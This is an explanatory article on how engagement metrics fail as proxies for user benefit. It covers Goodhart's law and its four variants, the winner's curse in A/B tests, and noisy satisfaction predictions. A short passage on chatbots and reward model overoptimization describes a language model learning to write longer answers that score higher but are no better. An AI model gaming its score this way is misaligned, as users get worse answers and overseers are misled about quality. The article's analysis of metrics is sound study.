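# Why engagement metrics stop tracking user benefit: noise, extremes, mistaken causes and gaming

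## What do engagement metrics measure, and what are they taken to show?

Engagement metrics measure how people use a digital product, such as how often they click, how many minutes they spend and whether they come back the next day. Companies that run social networks, video sites and chatbots use these metrics to decide which product changes to keep, and report some of the metrics to investors. Meta, for example, reported that Facebook averaged 2.11 billion daily active users in December 2023, up 6% from a year earlier.

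Companies also treat the counts as evidence that users benefit. People have other things to do and can close the app whenever they like, so if they stay longer or return more often, they are presumably getting something out of it. Used this way, the count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. Such proxies often track the goal well, but they tend to track it less well once someone starts optimizing them, which economists call Goodhart's law.

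### Time, sessions and return visits

Time spent is the number of minutes of use in a period, added up over all users or averaged per user. Measuring it takes some judgement, because a page can be open without anyone reading it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X, used a browser extension that checked every minute whether one of the platforms was the active page, and combined this with a log of posts newly appearing on screen.

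Session length is the duration of one continuous period of use. Each company decides how long a break must be to end a session, so if a user puts the phone down for ten minutes, one company may log a single long session and another may log two short ones. For chatbots, companies often count the messages in a conversation instead of measuring time.

A return visit is a new session that begins after an earlier one has ended. Daily active users (DAU) and monthly active users (MAU) count the people who visit in a given day or month. Retention is the share of users who are still using the product after a given time. If 1,000 people sign up in January and 300 of them are still active in April, three-month retention is 30%. The industry uses "retention" more loosely. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, preprint 2024, journal version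 2025) counts DAU, MAU and sessions as retention, since each reflects a choice to use the platform. It reserves "engagement" for what a user does with a single item, such as a click, a comment or the seconds spent looking at it. Engagement metrics in the wider sense include both.

These quantities fit together in one identity:

total time = active users × sessions per active user × average session length

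The same total can come from quite different behaviour. Each row below gives 6,000 minutes in a day.

| Active users | Sessions each | Minutes per session | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 20 | A regular audience visits morning, noon and evening |
| 300 | 1 | 20 | Three times as many people visit once |
| 100 | 12 | 5 | People check briefly all day long |
| 100 | 1 | 60 | People sit down once for an hour |

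An average leaves out how use is spread across people. If ninety people use the product for ten minutes each and ten people use it for eight and a half hours each, the total is also 6,000 minutes and the average is 60, but nobody's use is close to 60 minutes. A company that sees total time rise by 10% knows that at least one of the three factors rose, but it cannot tell from the total whether more people found the product worth opening or the same people found it harder to put down.

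### From predicted clicks to a ranked feed

A recommender is the software that chooses which posts, videos or products to show a user, and in what order. On most large platforms it works mainly from predictions of engagement. For every candidate post, a statistical model estimates the probability that this user will click on it, like it, comment on it and so on. The main clues are how the user treated similar posts and how other people have treated this one. The recommender multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by score:

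score = w₁ × p(click) + w₂ × p(comment) + …

Suppose one post has a 20% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a comment, and another has 10% and 5%. If clicks and comments have equal weight, the first post scores 0.21 and the second 0.15. If a comment has five times the weight of a click, the scores become 0.25 and 0.35, and the second post ranks higher. Real formulas often have hundreds more terms, including quality scores, which rate the item itself regardless of the viewer, such as whether it is spam. The resulting order can in turn affect engagement. *Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky, reports that a post's position strongly affected how often users liked or reposted it.

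Choosing the weights is harder than applying them. Cunningham and colleagues say there is no consensus on how to find the weights that keep the most users in the long run. Finding them by experiment would take many large, long trials. Past usage data are plentiful, but they mix the effect of what people saw with differences between users that the company does not observe.

So companies run A/B tests, in which they assign users at random to two versions of the product and compare the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the change. Platforms with over ten million monthly users run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). Tests typically last between three days and three months, but managers care about outcomes over quarters or years.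 To measure longer-term effects, some companies keep a holdout, a group of users who stay on an older or reduced version for months or years.

"The platform maximizes engagement" can therefore mean several things, and Cunningham and colleagues separate them into four levels.

| Level | What the metric does there | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Sets the target for a whole company or a team | DAU, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking content |
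| Team goal against a holdout | Shows what a team's new features added, typically over 6–12 months | Change in DAU, in posts displayed, in quality |
| Launch decision | Informs whether to release a change, typically after 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, in posts displayed, in quality |
| Ranking formula | Scores each item for each user | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

Some metrics that matter to a company can't be measured for a single post. Daily active users (DAU) is one, so a company that wants to raise DAU has to put other metrics into its ranking formula and hope that DAU rises as a result. This sometimes works. YouTube tuned its recommendations for clicks alone until 2012, when it added watch time to the target. According to the company's account, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, clicks dropped at first, but retention rose over the long term.

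The maker of a chatbot faces similar choices, even though there is no feed to sort. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that the ranking algorithm's place is taken by the language model itself or by the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company puts in front of every conversation. A company can also train several candidate models, give each to a slice of its users and release the one with the best numbers. Or it can train the model on signals from users, such as thumbs-up ratings, which makes replies that earn those signals more likely. One large difference from a feed is that optimization can change the content directly, because a chatbot writes its replies instead of picking among things that other people made. The choice of metric matters here too, and OpenAI counts return visits to ChatGPT among its signs of usefulness.

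### Ranked feeds against chronological ones

Ranking feeds by predicted engagement increases use. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that replace some users' ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. Facebook tested a partly chronological feed in 2018; time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election. Cunningham and colleagues report that time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

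From 2016 onwards, Twitter kept a holdout group of users on chronological timelines. Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, analysed a month of data from November 2021 and found more total activity among users with ranked timelines. In Cunningham and colleagues' summary, the holdout group had about 38% fewer impressions a day. An impression is one display of one post, so this figure can't be compared directly with the losses at Meta, which were measured in minutes.

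These percentages compare one whole system with another. The ranked feeds scored posts on many things besides predicted engagement, and the chronological feeds usually kept some quality filters and rules for variety, so the drop does not come only from removing the engagement predictions. The tests also measured only readers. If everyone moved to a chronological feed, posters would get different reactions and might well post different things.

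Some of the lost time went to competitors. Fortune (2023) reported that the users whom Meta moved off the algorithm spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites. Time on one platform therefore partly measures how well that platform competes with its rivals, and a person can switch platforms without gaining or losing much.

Evidence from X (formerly Twitter) is less one-sided. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a seven-week experiment with 4,965 users in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised a survey measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people differ). Switching users the other way lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The group that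 started on the algorithmic feed was about three times the size of the other, so a small sample does not explain the weaker result. Gauthier and colleagues also found that people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm after leaving it, so switching the algorithm off may not restore the feed they would have had without it.

A platform's own ranking also doesn't always maximize active time. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested several alternative rankings meant to reduce polarization. Taken together, they reduced active time on Facebook and Reddit, as one would expect if the companies had already tuned their feeds for time, but increased it on X. One of the rankings, Diverse Approval, however, reduced time on X and had no significant effect on the other two platforms.

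The large percentages from Meta and Twitter date from 2020 and 2021, and the systems have changed since. In October 2024, Meta credited better recommendations with an 8% increase in time spent on Facebook and a 6% increase on Instagram, according to NDTV's *AI-Driven Algorithm Increases Screen Time Of Facebook, Instagram Users*. Meta was describing its own product, but if its account is right, the gap between ranked and chronological feeds may now be wider.

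### What counts as a benefit

People spend more time with the ranked feed, which can be taken as evidence that they prefer it. Economists call a preference inferred from behavior a revealed preference. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) contrasts this with stated preference, what people say they value when they have a moment to reflect, and raises the possibility that ranking exploits automatic reactions. In the same study, Twitter users who were asked about tweets from their own timelines did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had selected. The comparison covered a single point in time, so it doesn't show what people would think of either feed after several months.

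User benefit can mean different things. The narrowest meaning is that the user completed a task, such as finding an address or fixing code. Companies observe what users do but have to guess at the purpose, so a search that ends after one query may have ended in success or in annoyance. Microsoft once deliberately degraded Bing's search results as a test. According to Sigerson and colleagues, users put more effort into refining their queries to complete the same task, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Activity therefore rose for a while even though the results were worse.

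A second meaning is considered satisfaction, the user's own judgment on reflection, such as whether a video was worth the time. A company has to ask users for this judgment, and it can ask about only a small fraction of what it shows. For the rest, platforms use models to predict the answers people would have given. Cunningham and colleagues write that one platform reported a typical correlation of around 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means that the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. Small changes in wording shift the results, and on a five-point scale it is hard to get anything other than a 4 or a 5. Companies can also ask about the product as a whole, but most ranking changes affect those answers too little to detect. An internal Facebook document described such measures as often too noisy to guide everyday product decisions.

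Wellbeing, meaning how a person's life is going, is the hardest to tie to a product, since work, health and family all act on it at the same time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad measures of this sort by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Effects that small call for very large tests. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

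n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. With d = 0.05 that is roughly 6,300 per group, and with d = 0.01 roughly 157,000, all of whom have to fill in a questionnaire. Clicks and minutes accumulate for every user without anyone asking.

Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018, comparing a new ranking with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general wellbeing. The experiment on X likewise found no significant effect on wellbeing, even where the algorithm raised engagement. These results are consistent with a feed that changes people's lives little, or with one that helps some people and harms others. Cunningham and colleagues add that an average change of 1% could be a 1% change for every user, or a 10% change for a tenth of them and none for the rest.

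## In which four ways can a metric stop tracking its goal?

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply, which they hoped to manage more easily than prices. Each country picked the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, worst of all for the measures the banks had targeted. That year the British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), he described this as a humorous, throwaway line based on only limited observation. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist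 Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

Neither wording explains why a metric stops tracking its goal. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that at least four mechanisms can cause this. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then gave each mechanism a simple model and divided most of them into subtypes.

All four fit into a notation that El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use:

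M = G + ξ

G is the goal, M is the metric, and ξ (xi) is the discrepancy M − G, so the equation M = G + ξ is true by definition. For a video app, G could be the number of minutes a day that a viewer would, on reflection, call well spent, and M the number of minutes the app records. Then ξ includes the minutes the viewer regrets and the minutes that ran while nobody was watching, minus any well-spent minutes the app failed to record. The variants differ in how ξ changes when someone pushes M up.

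### Regressional failure

Selecting for high M also selects for high ξ. In the simple model, ξ is random noise unrelated to G. A video can rank high on M because its G is high or because its ξ is high, and the videos at the very top usually have some of both. M therefore tends to overestimate their G.

If G and ξ both follow bell curves, the size of the shortfall is easy to work out. Measure everything as a distance from the average, and let ε be the standard deviation of ξ divided by that of G. Then

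expected G = M / (1 + ε²)

With ε = 1, a video that scores 10 minutes above average on M will be about 5 minutes above average on G, and one that scores 20 above will be about 10 above. The metric overstates the benefit, but the video with the highest M still has the highest expected benefit. Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that a Bayesian estimate, which pulls extreme readings back towards the average, removes this overstatement. To make that estimate, the company needs sound assumptions about how noisy M is.

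When a team at the video app tests fifty thumbnails and keeps the one with the most watch time, part of its lead is probably due to luck.

Regressional failure can produce a gap between M and G even when the two follow a joint bell curve. Under such a curve, the average G for each value of M lies on one straight line, however high M goes. If real data fall short by about as much as that line predicts, regressional failure is enough to explain the shortfall.

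### Extremal failure

Optimization can also push M beyond the range in which its relation to G has been observed. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the relation can differ outside that range.

The first is an oversimplified model, which treats the relation between metric and goal as a straight line because the curve doesn't show in the available data. Suppose that a viewer who watches for M minutes spends G = M − M²/200 of them well. The squared term is small for light users, so someone who watches for 10 minutes gets 9.5 good ones, and someone who watches for 20 gets 18. An analyst who has seen only light users will conclude that roughly nine minutes in ten are well spent, and will predict 90 good minutes for someone who watches for 100. That viewer would actually get only 50. Someone who watches for 150 minutes would get 37.5, which is fewer than if they had stopped at 100.

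The second way is a change of regime, in which the relation between the metric and the goal switches at some threshold. In the simple model, G equals M + x up to a threshold a, and M + y beyond it. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Better analysis of the ordinary range might show that the relation is curved, but it can't detect a switch that happens only outside that range.

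On the video app, autoplay keeps adding minutes after the viewer has fallen asleep.

A gap between metric and goal that appears only beyond the observed range suggests extremal failure. Demski and Garrabrant compare regressional failure to an interpolation error, made between known points, and extremal failure to an extrapolation error, made past the last known point. They consider extremal failure harder to anticipate because a company that optimizes weakly may see no sign of it.

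### Causal failure

A company can raise the metric M without advancing the goal G. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain. Choosing the days with the most umbrellas will find the rainy ones, but handing out umbrellas on a dry day won't make it rain.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where the company can intervene.

| Where the company intervenes | What happens to M and G | On the video app |
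|---|---|---|
| A shared cause of M and G | Both may rise, but the remaining differences in M say less about G | A bigger catalogue makes people watch more and enjoy it more. Once everyone has the full catalogue, differences in watch time depend more on who leaves videos running in the background |
| An intermediary between G and M | M can rise while G stays the same | People who like the app turn on notifications and therefore watch more. The company turns notifications on for everyone |
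| M itself | M rises while G stays the same | The company starts to count silent previews as watch time |

Intervening on a shared cause doesn't necessarily hurt anyone. The bigger catalogue helped viewers, but the company loses a guide to its next decision.

Manheim, in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, calls a failure causal only when the action changes the relation between the metric and the goal, and argues that a wrong causal model can also lead to regressional or extremal failure. For example, a builder may have an accurate model of the wind at a site, but putting enough turbines there slows the wind.

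A failure is causal if the gap disappears when someone selects cases with high M instead of producing them. In the notification example, the company could compare people who turned notifications on themselves with people for whom the company turned them on. If the first group is as satisfied as expected from its watch time and the second is not, the failure is causal.

### Adversarial failure

The last variant requires another party with its own aims, which on a video app is usually someone who makes or promotes videos. Manheim and Garrabrant split this variant by whether the company has given that party an incentive.

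When there is no incentive, Manheim and Garrabrant call the problem Campbell's law. In its original form, the law is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's version, the outsider knows which metric the company will select on and prepares for that. If A is the outsider's own goal, the company selects for high G + ξ after the outsider has already selected for high A × ξ. That product is high when A and ξ are both well above zero or both well below it. For example, a propagandist might put a false claim into gripping videos and the correction into dull ones. The claim and the correction are equally common across all the videos, but a recommender that selects on watch time promotes the gripping ones, so viewers mostly see the claim.

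When an incentive gives the outsider a reason to raise the metric M, the result is called a cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about British authorities in colonial India who offered a reward for dead cobras, which led some people to breed them. In the simple model, the reward adds M to whatever the outsider already wanted, so the outsider looks for a cause of M that the company overlooked or assumed was fixed. The outsider can also raise M by selection alone. An uploader who posts twenty cuts of a video and keeps the one with the most watch time makes the regressional or extremal problem worse without finding any new cause.

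On the video app, an uploader whom the company pays by the minute watched stretches a two-minute answer to ten minutes.

The test for this variant is whether the gap would vanish if nobody else responded to the metric. For example, researchers could compare newer videos with those people uploaded before they knew the app rewarded watch time.

### One rise in watch time, four explanations

Suppose a video app releases an update, and average watch time rises 5%, from 40 to 42 minutes a day. In the past, well-spent minutes rose along with watch time, but this time a survey shows that they have hardly changed. Any of the four variants could be responsible.

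| Variant | What may have happened | What the company would find |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | It tested twenty versions of the update and released the one with the largest measured gain | In a second test with new users, the same version gains only 3% |
| Extremal | One user in twenty went from two hours a day to two hours and forty minutes, and nobody else changed | Satisfaction rises with watch time up to two hours, where the earlier surveys stopped, and falls after that |
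| Causal | The update turned autoplay on for everyone | People who had turned autoplay on themselves are satisfied with the extra minutes, and the others are not |
| Adversarial | Uploaders learned that the app now promotes long videos, and padded theirs | Watch time and satisfaction still rise together for videos made before the update |

The second test in the first row corrects only for luck. If a version gains minutes because its exit button is hard to find, it will gain them again with new users, and the company will need the survey to find out that the extra minutes do users little good.

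An ordinary A/B test can also miss the adversarial explanation. Both groups watch videos from the same uploaders, so padding lengthens the videos in both groups and cancels out in the comparison. Uploaders may also need months to adapt, and a two-week test would end before they did.

A single incident can belong to several variants. For example, the winning version may be the one that turned autoplay on, and its measured gain may have been partly luck. Most of the real extra minutes may have come from people who were already watching for hours, and uploaders may have started padding their videos a month later. Each variant then accounts for some of the minutes, so it makes little sense to argue about which one the incident was.

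The survey could have found that well-spent minutes also rose by 5%. That would happen if, say, the update improved the search function and people found more videos they wanted to see.

### Objections to the taxonomy

The categories overlap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies language models optimized against a learned score of quality, treats causal failure as a generalization of regressional failure. In its example, informative answers tend to be long, so the scoring model may learn to reward length, and optimizing the score then produces longer answers that are no better. By the selection test above, this failure would be regressional as long as the system only picks among finished answers, and causal once training makes it write longer ones.

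In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz proposes replacing the whole scheme with one that treats every Goodhart failure as a mistake about a causal diagram. The mistake may concern which variables affect which, what mathematical form the effect takes, or how the random parts are distributed. These correspond roughly to causal, extremal and regressional failure, respectively. Adversaries have no category of their own and appear only as one reason why a previously correct diagram is out of date.

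Manheim and Garrabrant write that the forms often occur together but that defining them separately is still useful. The distinction helps a company because the remedies differ. Repeating a test exposes a gain that came from luck, but repeating the notification experiment would only reproduce the same worthless gain. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits the taxonomy with separating the cases, though not with fully formalising the problem.

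Another complaint is that the adversarial category is defined by who is involved, while the others are defined by how M and G are related. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* makes this complaint and adds that the mixture makes it hard to show that the categories cover everything without overlapping. The post also calls the adversarial category too broad, though its author has largely accepted the mixture of definitions. In a reply below the post, Manheim agrees that the adversarial category was less clear than the others and needed more work. He also argues that every failure with several parties is really one of the single-party failures, brought about by conflicting goals or poor coordination. If he is right, a failure can be both adversarial and one of the other types. For example, an uploader who pads videos raises M by a route that bypasses G, so the mechanism is causal. Recognizing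 that the failure is also adversarial lets the company anticipate that someone will probably look for a new route once it closes this one.

People also disagree about what Goodhart meant. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, argues that he meant a narrow problem that arises when policymakers use one quantity as a stand-in for another they can't observe directly. On this reading, a target is fine if it is the thing you care about. The number of smallpox infections remains a good measure of progress against smallpox, however hard a government tries to reduce it. Davies regards gaming as a separate and much more general problem. Goodhart's own later work gives gaming a larger place. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, model people who, at a cost to themselves, manipulate the inputs of a prediction model after it has learned from clean data. In the encyclopedia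 entry, Goodhart says that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique, the argument that people change their behaviour when the authorities change their methods of control. He adds that the authorities may also bend their own behaviour, or overlook manipulation by others, to claim they have met a target.

Regressional failure is the least clear example of Goodhart's law, and *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that it isn't one. If a coach picks basketball players by height, and taller players are better on average across the whole range of heights, then height is an imperfect measure of ability, but using it to pick players hasn't made it worse or broken the relationship between the two.

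The bell-curve model supports much of this objection. With ε = 1, the correlation between M and G is 0.71 over all videos but only about 0.30 among the top 1% by M, so the metric becomes a poorer guide to differences within the selected group. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that under bell curves this correlation goes to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly, and they call the result a very weak Goodhart's law. With other kinds of noise, the correlation can turn negative. Selecting on M is still worthwhile in the bell-curve model, because the top 1% by M are on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean on G, compared with 2.7 if the company could have selected on G directly. The harm comes when the company treats the selected videos' M as their G, because with ε = 1 it will then believe it has achieved twice as much as it has.

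## How much of a measured gain is noise?

A company that tests many changes and launches the one with the largest measured gain in engagement will usually deliver less benefit than that gain suggests, for two reasons. Every test has sampling error, so the measured effect on engagement differs from the true effect. The true effect on engagement is also only partly correlated with the effect on users. Larger tests reduce the sampling error but don't make engagement a better measure of user benefit.

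### Picking the best of many tests

Suppose a video app tests changes whose true effects on watch time follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5%. Each test measures its effect with an error that also has a standard deviation of 0.5%, since chance puts somewhat keener viewers in one group than in the other. If T is the standard deviation of the true effects and E that of the errors, the bell-curve formula for regressional failure becomes

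expected true gain = measured gain × T² / (T² + E²)

T and E are equal here, so on average half of any measured gain is real. Running more tests doesn't change that fraction, but it makes the winning gain bigger.

| Number of tests | Winner's measured gain | Winner's expected true gain | True gain of the best change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

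The estimate is about twice the true gain in every row, yet the app gains more from 10,000 tests (which a large platform can run in a year) than from 100. The last column is higher than the one before it because another change is often better than the one with the best result.

Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish it from regret, which is what a company loses by launching the wrong version. With 100 tests, the measured gain overstates the winner's true effect by 0.9 points, but the regret is only 0.4 points. To keep regret low, a company only needs to rank the versions correctly, and in their simulations the uncorrected averages did this best. Corrections help predict what the winner will deliver, but no single correction worked best everywhere, and some made the estimate so imprecise that a company could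 no longer tell whether the new version beat the old one.

When some tests are noisier than others, the change with the largest measured gain can have a smaller expected true gain than another change. Say a small test shows a gain of 2% with an error of 1%, and a large test shows 1% with an error of 0.25%. The formula gives an expected true gain of 0.4% for the small test and 0.8% for the large one, so the app should launch the change from the large test.

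### Evidence from repeated tests

In practice, nobody knows the true effects, but a second measurement of the same change can stand in for them. In *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2021) took 1,026 experiments by one product team and randomly split each experiment's users in half. Using only the first halves, they selected 168 experiments in which a measure of engagement had moved by more than chance would usually explain. Estimates from the second halves, which played no part in the selection, tended to be closer to zero. The first halves overstated effects more in experiments with fewer than twenty million users, and very large effects needed little correction.

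They also examined a sample of 519 tests, in which 68 engagement results passed the usual 5% threshold. If none of the changes tested had done anything, about 26 results would still have passed, so chance could account for more than a third of the apparent effects.

Meta has repeated some experiments with the same change and a new sample of users. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) uses 167 pairs of original and repeated experiments to test how well the first result predicts the second. Shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards zero as the formula above does, reduced the average error by 12% compared with using the first result unadjusted. A version with a weaker pull on large estimates reduced it by 21%. The repeats have sampling error too, so even a perfect correction would have left some error.

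The inflation adds up when a company sums the gains from everything it has launched. Kessler's *Overcoming the Winner's Curse* does this for an engagement metric in tests that Amazon ran in 2023. After shrinkage, the total was 41% of the sum of the measured gains. One product group kept 58% of its measured gain and another kept only 20%, which matters if the company uses these figures to divide its budget. Kessler had no repeated tests to check the 41% against, and it relies on the assumptions that true effects follow a bell curve and that the launched features don't influence one another's effects.

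### What the corrections cost

Shrinkage requires no extra users, but the company has to estimate T from past tests, and Deng and colleagues recommend at least 50 to 100. The method's weakness is its assumption that true effects follow a bell curve. If a few changes have far larger effects than a bell curve allows, shrinking every estimate by the same fraction underestimates real breakthroughs. In one of Deng and colleagues' simulations, nine in ten changes had no effect and some of the rest had large ones. For the most significant results, bell-curve shrinkage produced errors about 50% larger than no correction.

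Mudd and colleagues deal with this by replacing T² in the formula with (measured gain² + T²)/4, so a large estimate counts as evidence that large effects are possible. The two rules give quite different answers with the video app's numbers.

| Measured gain | Same fraction for all | Mudd and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| 1.8% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 4.8% |

If the true effects follow the bell curve, the first rule is right on average and the second overestimates how much of a 1.8% gain is real. The second rule does better when breakthroughs happen.

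Another remedy is to split each test's users in half, choose the winner using one half and estimate its effect using the other. Luck in the first half can't inflate the estimate from the second, so the estimate is unbiased. But the company chooses with only half the data, so in the example the true gain of the winner among 100 changes falls from 0.9% to 0.7%. A company willing to wait can avoid this loss by choosing with all its users and then repeating the winning test.

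Larger tests reduce the error itself. Quadrupling the number of users halves E, and 80% of a measured gain is then real. Mudd and colleagues object that a company can run fewer tests if each one is larger, which slows innovation. In the example, however, running fewer tests barely reduces the improvement viewers get. If each user can take part in only one test, the app can run 25 large tests instead of 100 small ones. The best of the 25 shows a gain of 1.1%, of which just under 0.9% is real, almost exactly the real gain from the best of the 100 small tests. The large tests also give the company a much more accurate estimate of that gain.

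### From watch time to benefit

Even a perfectly accurate estimate of watch time doesn't show whether the extra minutes benefited viewers. Suppose the app could score benefit on a scale where the effects of its changes also have a standard deviation of 0.5%. Suppose, for illustration, that the true effects on watch time and on benefit have a correlation of 0.3 across changes. The expected gain in benefit is then 0.3 times the true gain in watch time.

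| Number of tests | Measured gain in watch time | True gain in watch time | Gain in benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.27% |
| 10,000 | 2.7% | 1.4% | 0.41% |

In both rows, the true benefit to viewers is about 15% of the measured gain. If the app could have chosen by true benefit, the best of 100 changes would have delivered a gain of 1.3%.

Harder selection keeps helping as long as the correlation is positive. If it were −0.3, the values in the last column would be −0.27% and −0.41%, and testing more changes would do more harm, even if the app measured watch time without error. A company therefore needs to know at least the sign of the correlation.

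The company needs to know how the effects of app changes on engagement correlate with their effects on user benefit, which it could try to estimate from its past tests. Comparing users with one another won't reveal this, because people with more free time may both watch more and feel better without any change to the app having caused either.

### Luck that moves two metrics at once

Plotting each past test's measured effect on watch time against its measured effect on satisfaction can make the two effects look related when they are not, because both measurements come from the same people. If chance puts more enthusiastic viewers in the treatment group, that group will watch more and report more satisfaction, whatever the change did. This is called correlated measurement error.

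The same problem arises when a company uses short-run results to predict long-run ones. A lucky group scores high on both clicks this week and visits six months from now. Sigerson and colleagues describe using placebo experiments to expose the problem. Analysts take real data and randomly reshuffle which users count as treated. The placebos have no true effect, so the strong relation that pairs of metrics still show across them comes entirely from luck.

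Suppose the errors in watch time and satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8 and, as before, errors and true effects are equally large. The correlation between the measured effects across past tests is then the average of 0.8 and the correlation between the true effects.

| Correlation of the true effects | Correlation across past tests |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.40 |
| −0.3 | 0.25 |

In the last row, changes that raise watch time tend to lower satisfaction, but in the company's records they appear to raise it. Collecting more tests of the same size makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

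Splitting each test's users in half works here too. Analysts can take the effect on watch time from one half and the effect on satisfaction from the other, so that the two errors are independent. Noise still makes a real correlation look weaker than it is, but it no longer creates one where none exists. Sigerson and colleagues also list larger tests and direct adjustment, in which analysts estimate how strongly the errors are correlated and correct for it. Analysts can also use only the experiments with the strongest effects, where noise matters less, but the relation they find in these outliers may not hold for ordinary changes.

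Correlated errors also make it risky to treat a second metric as confirmation. Deng and colleagues point out that a second metric is more informative about the first when their true effects are closely correlated and their errors are not. Watch time and session length come from much the same behaviour, so if both rise in one test, the same chance variation may have raised both.

### Survey predictions are noisy too

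A company could try to avoid the second gap by asking users what they think and ranking by their predicted answers. But these predictions are noisy too. One platform described a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers as typical, though Cunningham and colleagues add that higher correlations are possible in some cases.

If predicted and actual answers both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.2, the post with the best predicted answer out of 100 will on average have an actual answer 0.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 if predictions were perfect. A feed that picks this post still does better than one that picks at random. The low correlation also doesn't show that clicks would be a better guide, since clicks could correlate even less with the same answers.

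The figure may also understate how good the predictions are. People answer surveys carelessly or in a passing mood, and no model can predict that part of their answers. If half of the variation in answers comes from carelessness and mood, a correlation of 0.2 with the answers means a correlation of about 0.28 with what people really think.

But some of the error isn't random. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the same model performed differently across users and kinds of content, such as cats and politics. If a model consistently overrates one subject, the mistakes don't cancel out over a long feed, and users see too much of that subject. The platforms suggested collecting more survey answers where the model does poorly.

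### When a click counts the same whatever it is worth

Engagement can also be a poor guide to benefit because it is coarse. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that records whether a user chose an item, but not how much the user valued it. On each visit the platform shows two items, and the user picks the better one or neither. Popular items are worth about 1 to everyone. Niche items are worth (1 − p)/p to a small fraction p of users, the fans, and −1 to everyone else, so their average value is zero. If p is 1%, a niche item is worth 99 to one user in a hundred.

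When users are offered two popular items, they choose something on 84% of visits. Replacing one of them with a niche item lowers this to 76% for most users. For the very few who are fans of the niche item, the rate rises modestly, to nearly 100%, while the value of a visit rises from about 2 to about 99. If fans are rare enough, the platform maximizes engagement by never showing niche items, so it never finds out who the fans are.

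Besbes and colleagues propose a simple alternative. The platform first shows each user one popular and one niche item, and uses the user's choices to update its estimate of the chance that they are a fan. Once the estimate drops below its starting value, the platform switches to popular items only. Fans almost always choose the niche item and other users choose it about 9% of the time, so most non-fans see only popular items from the second visit on. The platform never measures how much a user values an item, but it has to know in advance what popular items are worth and what share of users are fans.

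The results depend on how much weight the platform gives to future visits. In the table, a weight of 0.9 means that each visit counts 90% as much as the one before. The changes are relative to showing only popular items, when p is very small.

| Weight on the next visit | Change in engagement | Change in value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

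As the weight approaches 1, the policy comes close to the best possible result on both engagement and value.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumptions. Each fan values a niche item more when it has fewer fans, so the fans' total value stays large even as their number approaches zero. All of the extra value goes to fans, and everyone else loses a little. When Besbes and colleagues tried a smoother range of tastes and a platform that didn't know the values in advance, they again found large gains in value for small losses in engagement, but only for some of the distributions. Users in the model always choose what is best for them, so it leaves out regret and habit.

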